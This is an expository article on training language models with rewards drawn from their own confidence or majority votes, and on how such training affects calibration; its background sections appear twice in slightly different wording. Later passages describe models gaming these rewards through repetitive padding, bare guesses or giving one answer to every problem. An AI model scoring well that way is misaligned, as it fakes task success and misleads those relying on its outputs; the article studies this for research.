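# Rewarding a language model's own confidence: label-free reinforcement learning and its effect on calibration

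## Background: confidence, calibration and learning without labels

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason without an answer key. In the usual method, the model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each attempt with the known answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced the key with a number computed from the model's own output, such as the probability it gave to its own words or how many of its attempts ended in the same answer. This number can stand in for correctness only if confident answers tend to be right. Training also changes that confidence, and whether it remains informative afterwards is a question of calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right.

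### Tokens, probabilities and rollouts

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, or logit, $z_k$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Pretraining adjusts the model to assign high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A rollout is one complete answer produced this way, including its reasoning. Because the draws are random, the same model can give different rollouts for the same problem, and some may be right while others are wrong.

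Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is a standard measure of how spread out a next-token distribution is. It is 0.69 when two tokens share the probability equally and 0.06 when they split it 99% to 1%. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for long texts. For example, 500 tokens at 0.9 each give about $10^{-23}$. Measures of confidence along a rollout therefore usually average over its tokens.

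### Training against an answer key

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on people's preferences between answers. RLVR keeps the objective and puts a checking function $v$ where the reward model stood:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

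Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a rollout and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, so the second term penalizes drift from a reference model, normally the one training started from.

Most of the label-free work runs on an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect, so that training can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO gets that baseline from the other rollouts for the same problem. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts (64 per question in the original experiments), scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives each an advantage:

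$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in a rollout with a negative one. A clipping rule and the KL penalty keep the steps small. DeepSeekMath scored rollouts with a reward model trained on correctness judgements. RLVR now commonly uses a simpler reward, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not.

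If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A single correct rollout would get 2.65, and four correct rollouts would get 1.0 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

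Training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The DeepSeekMath team also compared K sampled answers per problem before and after training. The most common answer was correct more often after training, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer did not improve. The team tentatively interpreted this as training having promoted correct answers already among the model's likely ones, without adding new ability. If so, even training with correctness signals partly shifts probability among answers the model could already give, which makes it less surprising that a signal without labels might have some of the same effect.

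### What the advantage leaves out

Adding 0.5 to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, does not change the GRPO advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The advantages depend only on the order and relative spacing of the rewards. This hardly matters when rewards are 1 or 0, but it does when the reward is the model's confidence in each rollout. Three rollouts with confidences of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 receive advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do three with 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and three with 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902.

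Calibration concerns the absolute level of confidence, which drops out of these advantages. They are the same even if a model that is 90% sure ought to be 60% sure. The advantages therefore would not correct the level if it drifted, though this does not imply that GRPO must inflate confidence. The KL penalty ties the model to a fixed reference model, but that model may have been overconfident to begin with.

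### Why do without the key

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual reasons for training without labels. The first is that answer keys take human labour, and more training needs more and harder problems, each with a reliable answer. The second is that as models reach or pass expert level in a field, there may be nobody who can supply the answers. A third reason could be that existing labels contain many errors. DeepSeekMath estimates that roughly 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a set of human judgements on steps of mathematical reasoning, are wrong, even though trained annotators made them carefully.

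The argument from cost seems to me stronger than the argument from expertise.

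## Background: confidence, calibration and learning without labels

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason without an answer key. In the usual method, the model attempts each problem several times, a program compares every attempt with the known answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced the key with a number computed from the model's own output, such as the probability it assigned to its own words or how many of its attempts ended in the same answer. This number can stand in for correctness only if the model's confident answers tend to be right. Training then acts on that same confidence, so afterwards the confidence may no longer indicate whether an answer is right. That depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

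### Tokens, probabilities and rollouts

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, or logit, $z_k$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Pretraining adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A rollout is one complete answer produced this way, including the reasoning. Because the draws are random, the same model can produce different rollouts for the same problem, some right and some wrong.

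Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is a standard measure of the spread of a next-token distribution. It is 0.69 when two tokens share the probability equally and 0.06 when one of them has 99%. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for long texts. For example, 500 tokens with probability 0.9 each give about $10^{-23}$. Measures of confidence along a rollout therefore usually average over its tokens.

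### Training against an answer key

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on people's preferences between answers. RLVR keeps the objective and puts a checking function $v$ where the reward model stood:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

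Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a rollout, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, so the second term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training.

The algorithm that matters most here comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024): Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect, so that training can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO gets that baseline from the other rollouts for the same problem. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts (64 per question in the original experiments), scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives each an advantage:

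$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in a rollout with a negative one. A clipping rule and the KL penalty keep the updates small. DeepSeekMath scored rollouts with a reward model trained on correctness judgements. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simpler RLVR reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not.

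If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct rollout's advantage would be 2.65 if it were the only correct one, and 1.0 if four were correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. But when all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, *RePO* (2025) notes that their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

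Training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The DeepSeekMath team also measured how often the most common of K sampled answers was right, and how often at least one of the K was right. Only the first improved. They tentatively suggested that training had promoted correct answers already among the model's likely ones and had not added new ability. If so, even training with correctness signals consists partly of shifting probability among answers the model could already give, which makes it less surprising that a signal without labels might produce some of the same gains.

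### What the advantage leaves out

Adding 0.5 to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, does not change the GRPO advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages depend only on the order of the rewards and their relative spacing. If the reward is the model's confidence in each rollout, three rollouts with confidences of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 receive advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rollouts with confidences of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 receive the same advantages, as do rollouts with 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902.

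Calibration depends on the absolute level of confidence, which drops out of GRPO's advantages. The advantages are the same whether or not a model that is 90% sure ought to be 60% sure. This does not mean GRPO must inflate confidence, but nothing in the advantages would correct the level if it drifted. The KL penalty ties the model to a fixed reference model, but that model may have been overconfident to begin with.

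### Why do without the key

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the two usual reasons for training without labels. First, answer keys take human labour to produce, and further progress needs harder problems, each with a reliable answer. Second, as models reach or pass expert level in some field, there may be nobody who can supply the answers. Existing labels can also be wrong, and DeepSeekMath reports errors in roughly 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully annotated training set.

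The argument for label-free training is stronger when labels are expensive than when nobody can check the answers, because measuring calibration also requires correct answers. A researcher who is short of labels can keep a few hundred to test whether confidence still tracks correctness, but one who has none has to assume that whatever held on checkable problems carries over.

### Calibration and discrimination

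Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition that, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. No finite test set can check this for every value of $p$, so the usual measure sorts the predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

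$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ the number of all predictions, and acc and conf the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Here is an invented model with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
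| 0.85 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.195 |

The ECE is 0.35, which is very poor. The model's average confidence is 86%, but its accuracy is 51%. Its confidence is still quite informative, because nearly all answers with 0.95 confidence are right and nearly all those with 0.75 confidence are wrong. This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. A common measure of it is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. This model's AUROC is 0.87, where a random ranking would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

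Relabeling the three levels as 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10 reduces the ECE to zero and leaves the AUROC at 0.87. A different model could assign 0.51 to every answer and also reach an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

Practitioners routinely adjust the level of confidence without changing the ranking. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, changes the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). Accuracy can also improve during training while the quality of the probabilities gets worse. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer image classifier whose test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which the likelihood it gave to the correct labels also fell.

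GRPO compares rollouts only within a problem, so a confidence reward needs to separate correct from incorrect rollouts of the same problem. An AUROC over a whole test set also counts differences between problems. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right on all eight rollouts, at confidence 0.9, and a hard one wrong on all eight, at 0.6. The pooled AUROC is 1, but neither problem has both correct and incorrect rollouts for GRPO to compare. A high AUROC across problems is therefore weak evidence that confidence will make a good reward.

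### Three measurements called confidence

Papers use the word "confidence" for several quantities that can give conflicting results. One is token probability, averaged in various ways over the rollout. Token probabilities come directly from the softmax, so they need no extra computation, but they reflect the wording as well as the answer. A model can spread probability over many phrasings that all lead to the same answer. It can also assign high probability to most tokens in each rollout and still reach a different answer each time.

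Vote share is the fraction of rollouts that give a particular final answer, regardless of their wording. If six of eight rollouts end in 42, the vote share of 42 is 0.75. It estimates the probability that the model arrives at that answer by any route, and with eight samples it can only be a multiple of 1/8. He et al. divide internal rewards into those based on the model's probabilities and those based on agreement among samples. They add that voting requires a way to extract and compare answers, which exists for mathematics but not for many other tasks.

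Finally, a model can state its confidence as a percentage. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a model to do this and found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation harmed calibration. They had Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, state a probability from 1 to 99% that disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the observed outcome, which is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true one. Standard GRPO produced an ECE of 0.292. Without the division, the ECE was 0.036, at practically the same accuracy (0.67 against 0.68). On synthetic data with known true rates, standard GRPO pushed the stated probabilities to the lowest available value wherever the true rate was below one half, and to the highest wherever it was above.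 The AUROC also fell, from 0.82 to 0.75, because predictions with the same stated probability can't be ranked against each other.

This happens because the spread of rewards in a group depends on which outcome occurred. Once the stated probabilities cluster above one half, rewards vary more in the groups where the event did not happen. Dividing by that larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, which pushes the probabilities even higher. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project on training models to forecast events, generalizes the analysis and concludes that the distortion may sharpen the stated distribution, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes, depending on the spreads.

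This distortion appeared with true outcomes as labels, so it comes from the algorithm, not from internal rewards. A label-free method that uses standard GRPO could therefore have a distortion from the division in addition to any effect of its reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives a hint of the size from a related case, a bonus that rewards varied answers, where the division moved the point at which training settles by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

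### Entropy minimization before language models

Using a model's own certainty as a teacher is an old idea in machine learning. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, considered a classifier with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Under the ordinary likelihood the unlabelled examples contribute nothing, so using them takes an assumption. Theirs was that the classes overlap little, in which case a good classifier should be sure of itself almost everywhere. They maximized

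$$C(\theta,\lambda) = L(\theta) - \lambda\, H(\theta)$$

with $L$ the log-likelihood of the labelled data, $H$ the average entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled data, and $\lambda$ a weight. Over 75 synthetic settings the average error came to 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same classifier without the unlabelled data and 10.4% with every label known. The gain was modest, and it was largest where the classes were well separated. When they built data in which the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, cross-validation set $\lambda$ close to zero and the method did no harm. That safeguard depends on having some labels.

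Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) applied a closely related method to deep networks. At every update, the network trains on labelled images and on unlabelled ones, treating its most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true label. This again lowers entropy and pushes the boundary between classes into regions with little data.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) removed labels from the adaptation step. The method shows a trained image classifier unlabelled test images from a changed environment and updates it as it goes to lower the entropy of its predictions. For a single image, this objective has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the class that is already most likely. To avoid this, Tent optimizes over whole batches and adjusts only shared scaling parameters, which make up less than 1% of the network. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted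 photographs, its error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the strongest simple baseline.

The outcome depended on the classifier's initial error. When a classifier trained on photographed house numbers was adapted to handwritten digits, Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass. In the opposite direction, lowering the entropy raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) also reports that adapting on high-entropy samples can hurt performance and that errors can accumulate as adaptation continues.

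## The rewards: how each method turns confidence into a score

The entropy methods for image classifiers had one prediction per image. A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, often several hundred in one solution, but GRPO needs a single score per rollout. Most label-free methods compute this score by measuring how sharp each next-token distribution is and combining the results. Others don't use the probabilities and instead count how many rollouts end in the same answer. The choice of measure and the way it is combined determine which kinds of text can score highly without being correct.

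### Self-certainty and one training step of Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method named Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as its only reward. For a rollout $y$ of $T$ tokens, with $p_t(j)$ the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $t$ and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary $V$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SC}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(j)\big)$$

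The score is zero if the model gives every token the same probability at every step. It grows as the distributions move away from uniform, and it has no upper limit, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as any token's probability approaches zero.

Each training step uses 128 of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. The model writes seven rollouts for each problem, and the software computes the self-certainty of all 896 without checking their final answers. GRPO then compares the seven rollouts for each problem with one another. Suppose two score 14, three score 15 and two score 16. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 0.76, so the advantages are −1.32, 0 and 1.32. The update makes the top two rollouts more likely and the bottom two less likely, subject to a KL penalty with weight 0.005. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch of rollouts.

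With an answer key, a group of seven wrong rollouts produces no update because they all get the same reward. Self-certainty scores almost never tie, so Intuitor updates the model on almost every group. If all seven rollouts are wrong, the update makes the most confident ones more likely.

GRPO treats the score as a fixed number attached to the rollout and does not differentiate it. Intuitor therefore raises self-certainty only indirectly, by making the model more likely to write the kind of text along which self-certainty was already high. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests both approaches. One method differentiates the entropy itself on the model's own unlabelled outputs, while the reinforcement-learning method, EM-RL, uses entropy only as a score.

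### Entropy, and why it can disagree with self-certainty

RENT, a method that Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, also train with GRPO, rewards low average token-level entropy:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in V}p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

Negative entropy also measures distance from the uniform distribution, since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \log|V| - H(p)$. Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, reverses the order of the two distributions to $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's probability, while self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including those the model would almost never write.

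The two measures can disagree even with a vocabulary of four tokens. The values below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Distribution | Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

A splits almost all its probability evenly between two tokens, while B has a clear favourite. B is more confident by entropy, but A scores much higher on self-certainty. Each of A's two unlikely tokens adds $-\tfrac14\ln(4\times 0.001) = 1.38$ to its self-certainty, and each likely token subtracts 0.17. In B, each of the three unlikely tokens adds only 0.53, and the favourite subtracts 0.32. C also scores below A, even though its favourite has a probability of 97%.

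So self-certainty mostly measures how little probability the model gives to the tokens it rejects. If the two unlikely tokens in A fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, self-certainty would rise from 2.42 to 3.57, even though the other two tokens would still be equally likely. Entropy would only fall from 0.71 to 0.70. In a real model, the most likely token counts for far less of the average. Qwen2.5, the open model family used in most of these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the most likely token has a weight of about 1/150,000.

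The two measures will often agree, because a model that becomes surer of one token usually lowers the probability of all the others. They can disagree only where the model has ruled out nearly every token but remains undecided between a few. Such positions may well matter in a mathematical solution, for example where the next token could be a plus or a minus sign.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses a related measure, the negative average log-probability of only the $k$ most likely tokens. If $k$ covers the whole vocabulary, this equals self-certainty plus a constant, so A still scores higher than B (3.80 to 2.65). With $k=2$, B scores higher (1.80 to 0.70), so the ranking depends on how much of the tail is included.

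Prabhudesai and colleagues call Intuitor's reward mode-seeking, meaning that it favours a single peak, and their own mode-covering. In the four-token example, however, their entropy reward is higher for the distribution with one peak, and Intuitor's self-certainty is higher for the one with two.

### Why Intuitor uses self-certainty

Zhao and colleagues argue for rewarding confidence because language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks and high confidence often goes with correctness. This argument would justify an entropy-based reward equally well. To support self-certainty in particular, they cite earlier work by Kang and colleagues, who used it to pick the best of several candidate answers. It worked well, and it was the only confidence measure in that comparison that became more useful as the number of candidates grew.

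Zhao and colleagues also cite reports that self-certainty is less biased towards long outputs than entropy or perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability). This is their most specific argument against entropy, but it relies on other work about selecting among finished answers, whose lengths are fixed. Training is a harder setting because the model can change the length of its answers in response to the reward.

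When Zhao and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Intuitor produced significantly longer rollouts than GRPO with an answer key. They interpret this as more detailed reasoning, and argue that a model can raise its confidence in a final answer by working through more steps first. This is plausible, but a reward biased toward length would also lengthen the rollouts, so the result does not rule out that bias.

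### Adding up or averaging

Whether a confidence score favours long or short outputs depends a great deal on whether it sums over the tokens or averages them. EM-RL sums. Agarwal and colleagues tried two versions of the reward:

$$r_{\text{seq}}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x), \qquad r_{\text{tok}}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

The sequence version rewards a rollout with its log-probability, and the token version with the negative sum of its token-level entropies. The two rewards have the same average over all the rollouts the model might write, but they can differ a lot on a single rollout. At a position with distribution B, the token version always adds −0.40. The sequence version adds −0.09 if the model drew the most likely token and −3.51 if it drew one of the others, which also averages −0.40. The sequence version penalizes a rollout for containing an unlikely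 token, while the token version penalizes it for positions where the model was unsure, whichever token it drew.

Agarwal and colleagues expect the sequence reward to suit shorter mathematical problems, where a few different lines of reasoning are acceptable. They expect the token reward to suit long solutions, where being more deterministic at every step might keep the model from getting lost.

Neither sum can be positive, and every additional token can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The shortest output therefore has an advantage that has nothing to do with whether it is right. Averaging removes this advantage but creates another problem. Here are three invented rollouts for the same problem:

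| Rollout | Tokens | Total entropy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Guess with no reasoning | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Worked solution, then 400 tokens repeating its last line | 500 | 54 | 0.11 |

A reward based on the total, as in EM-RL, would favour the guess. A reward based on the average, as in RENT, would favour the repetition, because a model copying its own text is nearly certain of each next token. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so repetition can raise it too. Neither the total nor the average would rank the plain worked solution first.

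The KL penalty makes both shortcuts less attractive, since a model that usually writes worked solutions has to change a lot to stop writing them. The penalty is weak in EM-RL, with a weight of 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues also stopped training early based on validation results, which limits how far the model can follow a shortcut.

EM-RL also uses a different algorithm from Intuitor and RENT. It draws four rollouts per problem and uses RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other three rollouts from each rollout's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. EM-RL should therefore avoid the distortion that Bereket and Leskovec traced to this division. But without the division, problems whose rollouts vary more in total entropy get larger updates, and these will often be problems with long solutions.

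### The probability of the whole text

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, call their method Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence, or RLSC. Its reward is the probability of the rollout as a whole:

$$r(y) = \pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$$

This reward is the exponential of EM-RL's sequence reward, so it ranks rollouts identically but spaces them very differently. A rollout with a log-probability of −50 earns about 150 times as much as one with −55, so nearly all the reward in a group can go to a single rollout. That rollout will tend to be short. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a text of 100 tokens earns about $2\times10^{18}$ times as much as one of 500.

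The model draws $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ and then earns $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for it, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)^2$$

This is the probability that two independent rollouts for the same problem are identical word for word. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always writes the same text for that problem, whatever that text is. Wording a correct solution in different ways lowers the probability, even though the different wordings are equally good for a user.

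### The gap between the top two answer tokens

Most tokens in a solution are connecting words and routine algebra, and the model's confidence in them may be only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy, while confidence in the early tokens hardly correlated with it at all.

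van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, measure confidence only on the tokens of the final answer. Their method, RLSF, takes the difference between the two highest probabilities at each of the $M$ answer tokens and averages it:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\big)$$

Here $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at the $i$-th position of the answer. Distribution A scores 0 and B scores 0.88, so, like entropy, this measure rates B as more confident. Van Niekerk and colleagues prefer the gap to the raw probability because a token's probability can look high even when the second most likely token is almost as probable.

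RLSF uses $c$ to rank responses, not as a reward on each rollout. For each prompt, it takes the ten most likely opening tokens and extends each one into a full response, always choosing the most likely next token. To find the answer in a response, it appends "So the answer is", lets the model complete the sentence, and looks for the same string in the original text. It then ranks the ten responses by $c$ and forms pairs in which the more confident response is marked as better. These pairs train a separate reward model, which is used to train the language model with PPO. A second variant trains the language model directly on the pairs by preference optimization, which van Niekerk and colleagues concede is not, strictly speaking, reinforcement learning.

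A frozen copy of the model supplies all the confidence scores before training begins, so the model being trained cannot raise its reward by becoming more certain of its answers. This is possible in Intuitor, RENT, EM-RL and RLSC, where each update changes the distributions that produce the next scores. The model can still exploit mistakes in the reward model, and any confident errors the frozen copy makes go into the pairs as preferred answers. The gap also does not account for how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning has already stated a wrong result, the model may repeat it at the end with near certainty. RLSF is the only one of these methods designed to improve calibration, and its calibration results are mixed.

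### Voting: one training step of TTRL, and SRT

The majority-vote methods ignore token probabilities altogether. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply the vote to test-time reinforcement learning, so the training problems are the unlabelled benchmark questions on which they will later score the model. If $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $i$ out of $N$, the pseudo-label and the reward are

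$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

The most frequent answer wins even if its vote share is far below one half, so this is strictly a plurality vote. In the published pseudo-code, a tie goes to the answer that appeared first.

For each problem, TTRL samples 64 responses. A program extracts the final answers and, as *SelectTTRL* (2026) specifies, converts them to a standard form so that equal answers match. On a hard competition problem whose correct answer is 204, for example, 11 responses might end in 113, four in 204, and the other 49 in many other numbers. The pseudo-label would then be 113, the most common answer, with a vote share of 17%.

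TTRL then keeps 32 of the 64 responses for the update, to save computation. If six of them have the answer 113, the mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation 0.39. The six get advantages of 2.08, and the other 26 get −0.48, including any with the answer 204. GRPO makes the six more likely, and TTRL takes a new vote the next time the problem comes up. Zuo and colleagues went through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, 80 times.

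TTRL can work even when many pseudo-labels are wrong, and Zuo and colleagues explain this with an effect they call "Lucky Hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it still does when the pseudo-label is wrong, unless the two match. In the invented example, 49 of the 64 rewards are correct. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, began training on AIME 2024, 37% of its pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were right. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the predictions, so few wrong answers matched a wrong pseudo-label.

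The 92% is only about 5 points higher than the accuracy of giving every rollout a reward of 0, because the same model solved about 13% of these problems per attempt before training. The model would have learned nothing from that constant reward. Only rollouts with a reward of 1 get a positive advantage, and when the majority answer is wrong, all of those rollouts are wrong, however many of the 0 rewards are correct. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the reward as reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority.

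In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same reward under the name Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). They use it mainly on ordinary training sets. Each step uses 16 problems with 32 rollouts each, and all 32 are used for both voting and training. Rollouts without a readable answer don't count in the vote, and SRT drops a problem from the step if none of its rollouts has a readable answer. SRT uses RLOO, so a small plurality changes the model less than in TTRL. For example, if the most common answer appears in six of 32 rollouts, those six get advantages of 0.84 and the others −0.19.

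Padding an answer or cutting its reasoning short does not by itself raise a vote reward, because the wording has no effect on it. Zuo and colleagues say that majority voting mitigates reward hacking, the practice of scoring well without doing the task. Shafayat and colleagues are less optimistic because the vote rewards agreement whether or not the shared answer is right, so a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum. They expect models to drift towards that solution in long training wherever it is easier to learn than the mathematics, and some of their long runs ended that way.

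Majority voting also discards information about the losing answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that an answer with nearly as many votes as the winner gets the same reward of 0 as one that appeared once. Agarwal and colleagues included a graded baseline that rewards each rollout with its answer's vote share. In the invented example, 204 would earn 0.06 and 113 would earn 0.17. This ranks the minority answers by their votes, but a wrong majority answer still gets the highest reward.

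### What each reward needs

| Method | What the score uses | Extractable answer | Rollouts needed for one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor, RENT, EM-RL (token version) | Full next-token distribution at every position | No | 1 |
| EM-RL (sequence version), RLSC | Probability of each token drawn | No | 1 |
| RLSF | Top two probabilities at each answer token | Yes | 1, but ranking needs several |
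| TTRL, SRT | Final answers only | Yes | Many: 64 in TTRL, 32 in SRT |

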